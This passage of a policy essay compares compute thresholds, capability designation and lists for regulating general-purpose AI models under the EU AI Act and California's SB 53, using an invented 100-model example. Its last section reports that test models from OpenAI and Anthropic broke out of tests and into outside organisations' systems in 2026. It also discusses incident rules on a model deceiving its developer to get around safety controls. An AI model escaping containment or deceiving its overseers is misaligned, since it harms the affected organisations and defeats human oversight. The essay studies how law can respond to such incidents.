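| Threshold alone | 16 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Hybrid designation | 19 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| List alone | At most 12 | At least 8 | 0 | 12 |

The last column makes the decisions look more alike than they are. In a rebuttal, the provider gathers the evidence and the regulator checks it. Before designating a model, the regulator has to find it. If it had no leads and examined the 70 models below the threshold in random order, it would need to examine about 43 of them, on average, to find three dangerous ones. A regulator with only a list would need to examine about 58 of the 100 models to find the twelve it designates. Tips and public benchmark results would shorten both searches, but three designations could still take more work than 14 rebuttals.

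The example also assumes that the regulator makes no mistakes about dangerous models. Providers of these models can contest the presumption too, and 16 such rebuttals would raise the number of decisions to 33. If the regulator wrongly accepted three of those rebuttals, the hybrid would miss four dangerous models, as many as the threshold alone. A fourth mistake would make it worse than the threshold at catching dangerous models, although it would still burden fewer harmless ones. This risk is a good reason to set a demanding standard of proof for rebuttals, as the EU laws do.

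### Too few officials

Suppose the regulator running the hybrid can also make only 12 decisions. It could designate the three missed models first and use the other nine to rule on rebuttals. At the same success rate, about six rebuttals would succeed. The law would then miss one dangerous model and burden eight harmless ones.

If the regulator dealt with rebuttals first, it would use all 12 decisions on them, and about nine rebuttals would succeed. Only five harmless models would still bear the burden of regulation, but all four dangerous ones would stay outside the law. I expect an understaffed regulator would gradually end up with this result, because it would get complaints from companies waiting for an answer but not about dangerous models that nobody has noticed.

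If the regulator makes no decisions, the hybrid works as a plain threshold and still covers 16 dangerous models, while the list covers none. This is the hybrid's main advantage over a list, and it matters for the AI Act because the Act's evaluation unit is small.

At the other extreme, a list alone can be the better choice when the regulated class is small and officials already know most of its members. A regulator that could make 20 correct decisions would then cover every dangerous model and no harmless ones.

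### Slow decisions

Suppose developers replace each model after 18 months. The table below shows the total number of months that dangerous models are in use without the extra duties, depending on how long after release a designation takes effect.

| Time until designation | Threshold alone | Hybrid designation | List alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 144 |
| 9 months | 72 | 45 | 252 |
| 18 months | 72 | 72 | 360 |

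With a nine-month delay, the hybrid leaves three dangerous models unregulated for nine months each and one for the full 18 months, a total of 45 model-months. The list leaves twelve unregulated for nine months and eight for 18, a total of 252. Nine months is near the low end of the roughly eight to thirteen months the Commission took to designate services below the Digital Markets Act's thresholds.

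Slow decisions on rebuttals burden companies if they have to comply while they wait, as the AI Act requires. The threshold alone imposes 252 months of needless duties for the 14 harmless models. The hybrid imposes 72 months if rebuttals succeed immediately, 162 if they take nine months, and 252 if they take 18, the same as the threshold alone.

Suspending the duties during a contest, as the Digital Markets Act does, would reduce the burden on providers of harmless models, but it would be risky here. The providers of the 16 dangerous models above the threshold would then have a reason to contest even with weak arguments. If each delayed its duties by nine months, the hybrid's total in the table would rise from 45 to 189, far above the 72 for a threshold with no rebuttals. The AI Act's harsher rule is probably right, provided the Commission decides quickly.

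### Objections to individual decisions

Critics can reasonably object that discretion invites lobbying. A company that wants to stay off a list can pressure the officials who write it, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which is also responsible for industrial and trade policy. Thresholds attract lobbying too, as the French campaign to revise the 10^25 figure showed. But a company that wants a higher threshold has to ask for a public change that also benefits its competitors, while a decision not to designate one model leaves no public record.

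A duty to give reasons doesn't help much, because it applies only when the regulator acts. Letting someone outside the regulator force it to consider a case helps more. The AI Act's scientific panel can do this with a qualified alert, which the AI Office must either act on or close.

Slow naming is a nearly decisive objection to a list alone. It is a weaker objection to a hybrid, because the threshold already covers most of the dangerous models. However, the table counts every dangerous model equally. If one of the four models that the threshold missed is the most dangerous of the 20, or if its developer has published the weights, the nine-month delay in naming it could matter more than all the other figures.

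The complaint that an unused designation power deters nobody looks right for now. The Commission has not announced the designation of any model under the AI Act, and a developer planning a powerful model below 10^25 operations has little reason to expect one. There is no public evidence that any developer has taken extra precautions for fear of designation.

Besides deterring companies, the power lets the Commission respond quickly to new evidence. If researchers discovered that a small model could help people make biological weapons, the Commission could open a case the same day, whereas California would have to pass a statute. The Commission has used the similar power in the Digital Markets Act for three services, so there is some reason to think it would act on clear evidence.

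Companies also object that they cannot predict an individual decision. California's SB 53 reflects this concern by requiring the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Designation by capability does badly on all three, since a developer may not know what a model can do until the model is trained.

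The stricter duties start only with the designation decision, so the provider risks a future expense but not a penalty for guessing wrong. The uncertainty still makes budgeting difficult for a small company, which might suddenly need a security team.

Perfect predictability also makes a threshold easier to avoid. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and nobody can designate a model below it, a developer can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and be certain of escaping the rules. Heim and Koessler count early and simple measurement among the strengths of training compute, but they do not think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take.

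### Models that are still in testing

Thresholds and designations apply only to models that the law covers. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If a model in testing falls within that exclusion, the compute presumption does not apply to it, however large it is.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues from this definition and those of "provider" and "placing on the market" that the Act's drafters were thinking of finished products. It suggests that the Commission could still designate an unreleased model, but that the duties would probably not all apply to tests before release. Even the suggestion about designation seems to overstate the Commission's power, because Article 51 allows it to classify only general-purpose AI models.

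The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, and that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 14 October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring, but she did not name the companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

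The Commission thinks that the Act covers testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The article also reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI should have reported an earlier testing incident under the Act, which would make little sense if testing were exempt.

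Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. Constantin reports that some told Euronews the research exemption exempts testing from the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

Some test models are easier to bring within the Act than others. If a company is testing a new version built on the same pre-training run as a model it already sells in the EU, the Commission can argue that the model is on the market and that the tests are part of its lifecycle. It can make a similar argument about a model the company already uses internally to run a commercial service.

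A completely new model is a harder case. Suppose a developer starts training one in January, it breaks out of a test in June, and the managers decide in October whether to sell it. If they release it, the Commission can say the duties had applied since January, but if they abandon it, the developer can say it was only ever a research model. Whether the developer had to report the June incident would then depend on a decision not made until October. The Commission's reading avoids this absurd result, but only by stretching the exclusion for research quite far.

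Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the summer's best-known incident but may not require companies to report future ones. The Commission may soon have to defend its reading of the Act. On 6 December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

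The simpler state laws cover unreleased models better than the hybrid does. SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training a frontier model, whether or not they ever sell it, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development and internal use. The New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same wording.

The state laws have a different weakness in that they set a high bar for reportable incidents. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if SB 53 fully covered a model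 that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer might have nothing to report.

In the invented example, the gap would be easy to overlook because the law covers all 100 models. If there were also five dangerous models still in testing, and the exclusion applied to them, the hybrid would miss six dangerous models instead of one. Hiring more staff, making faster decisions or lowering the threshold would not help with those five. The Commission cannot change the definition of a general-purpose AI model by delegated act, so unless the EU courts accept its broad reading, only new legislation can bring the five models within the Act before their release.
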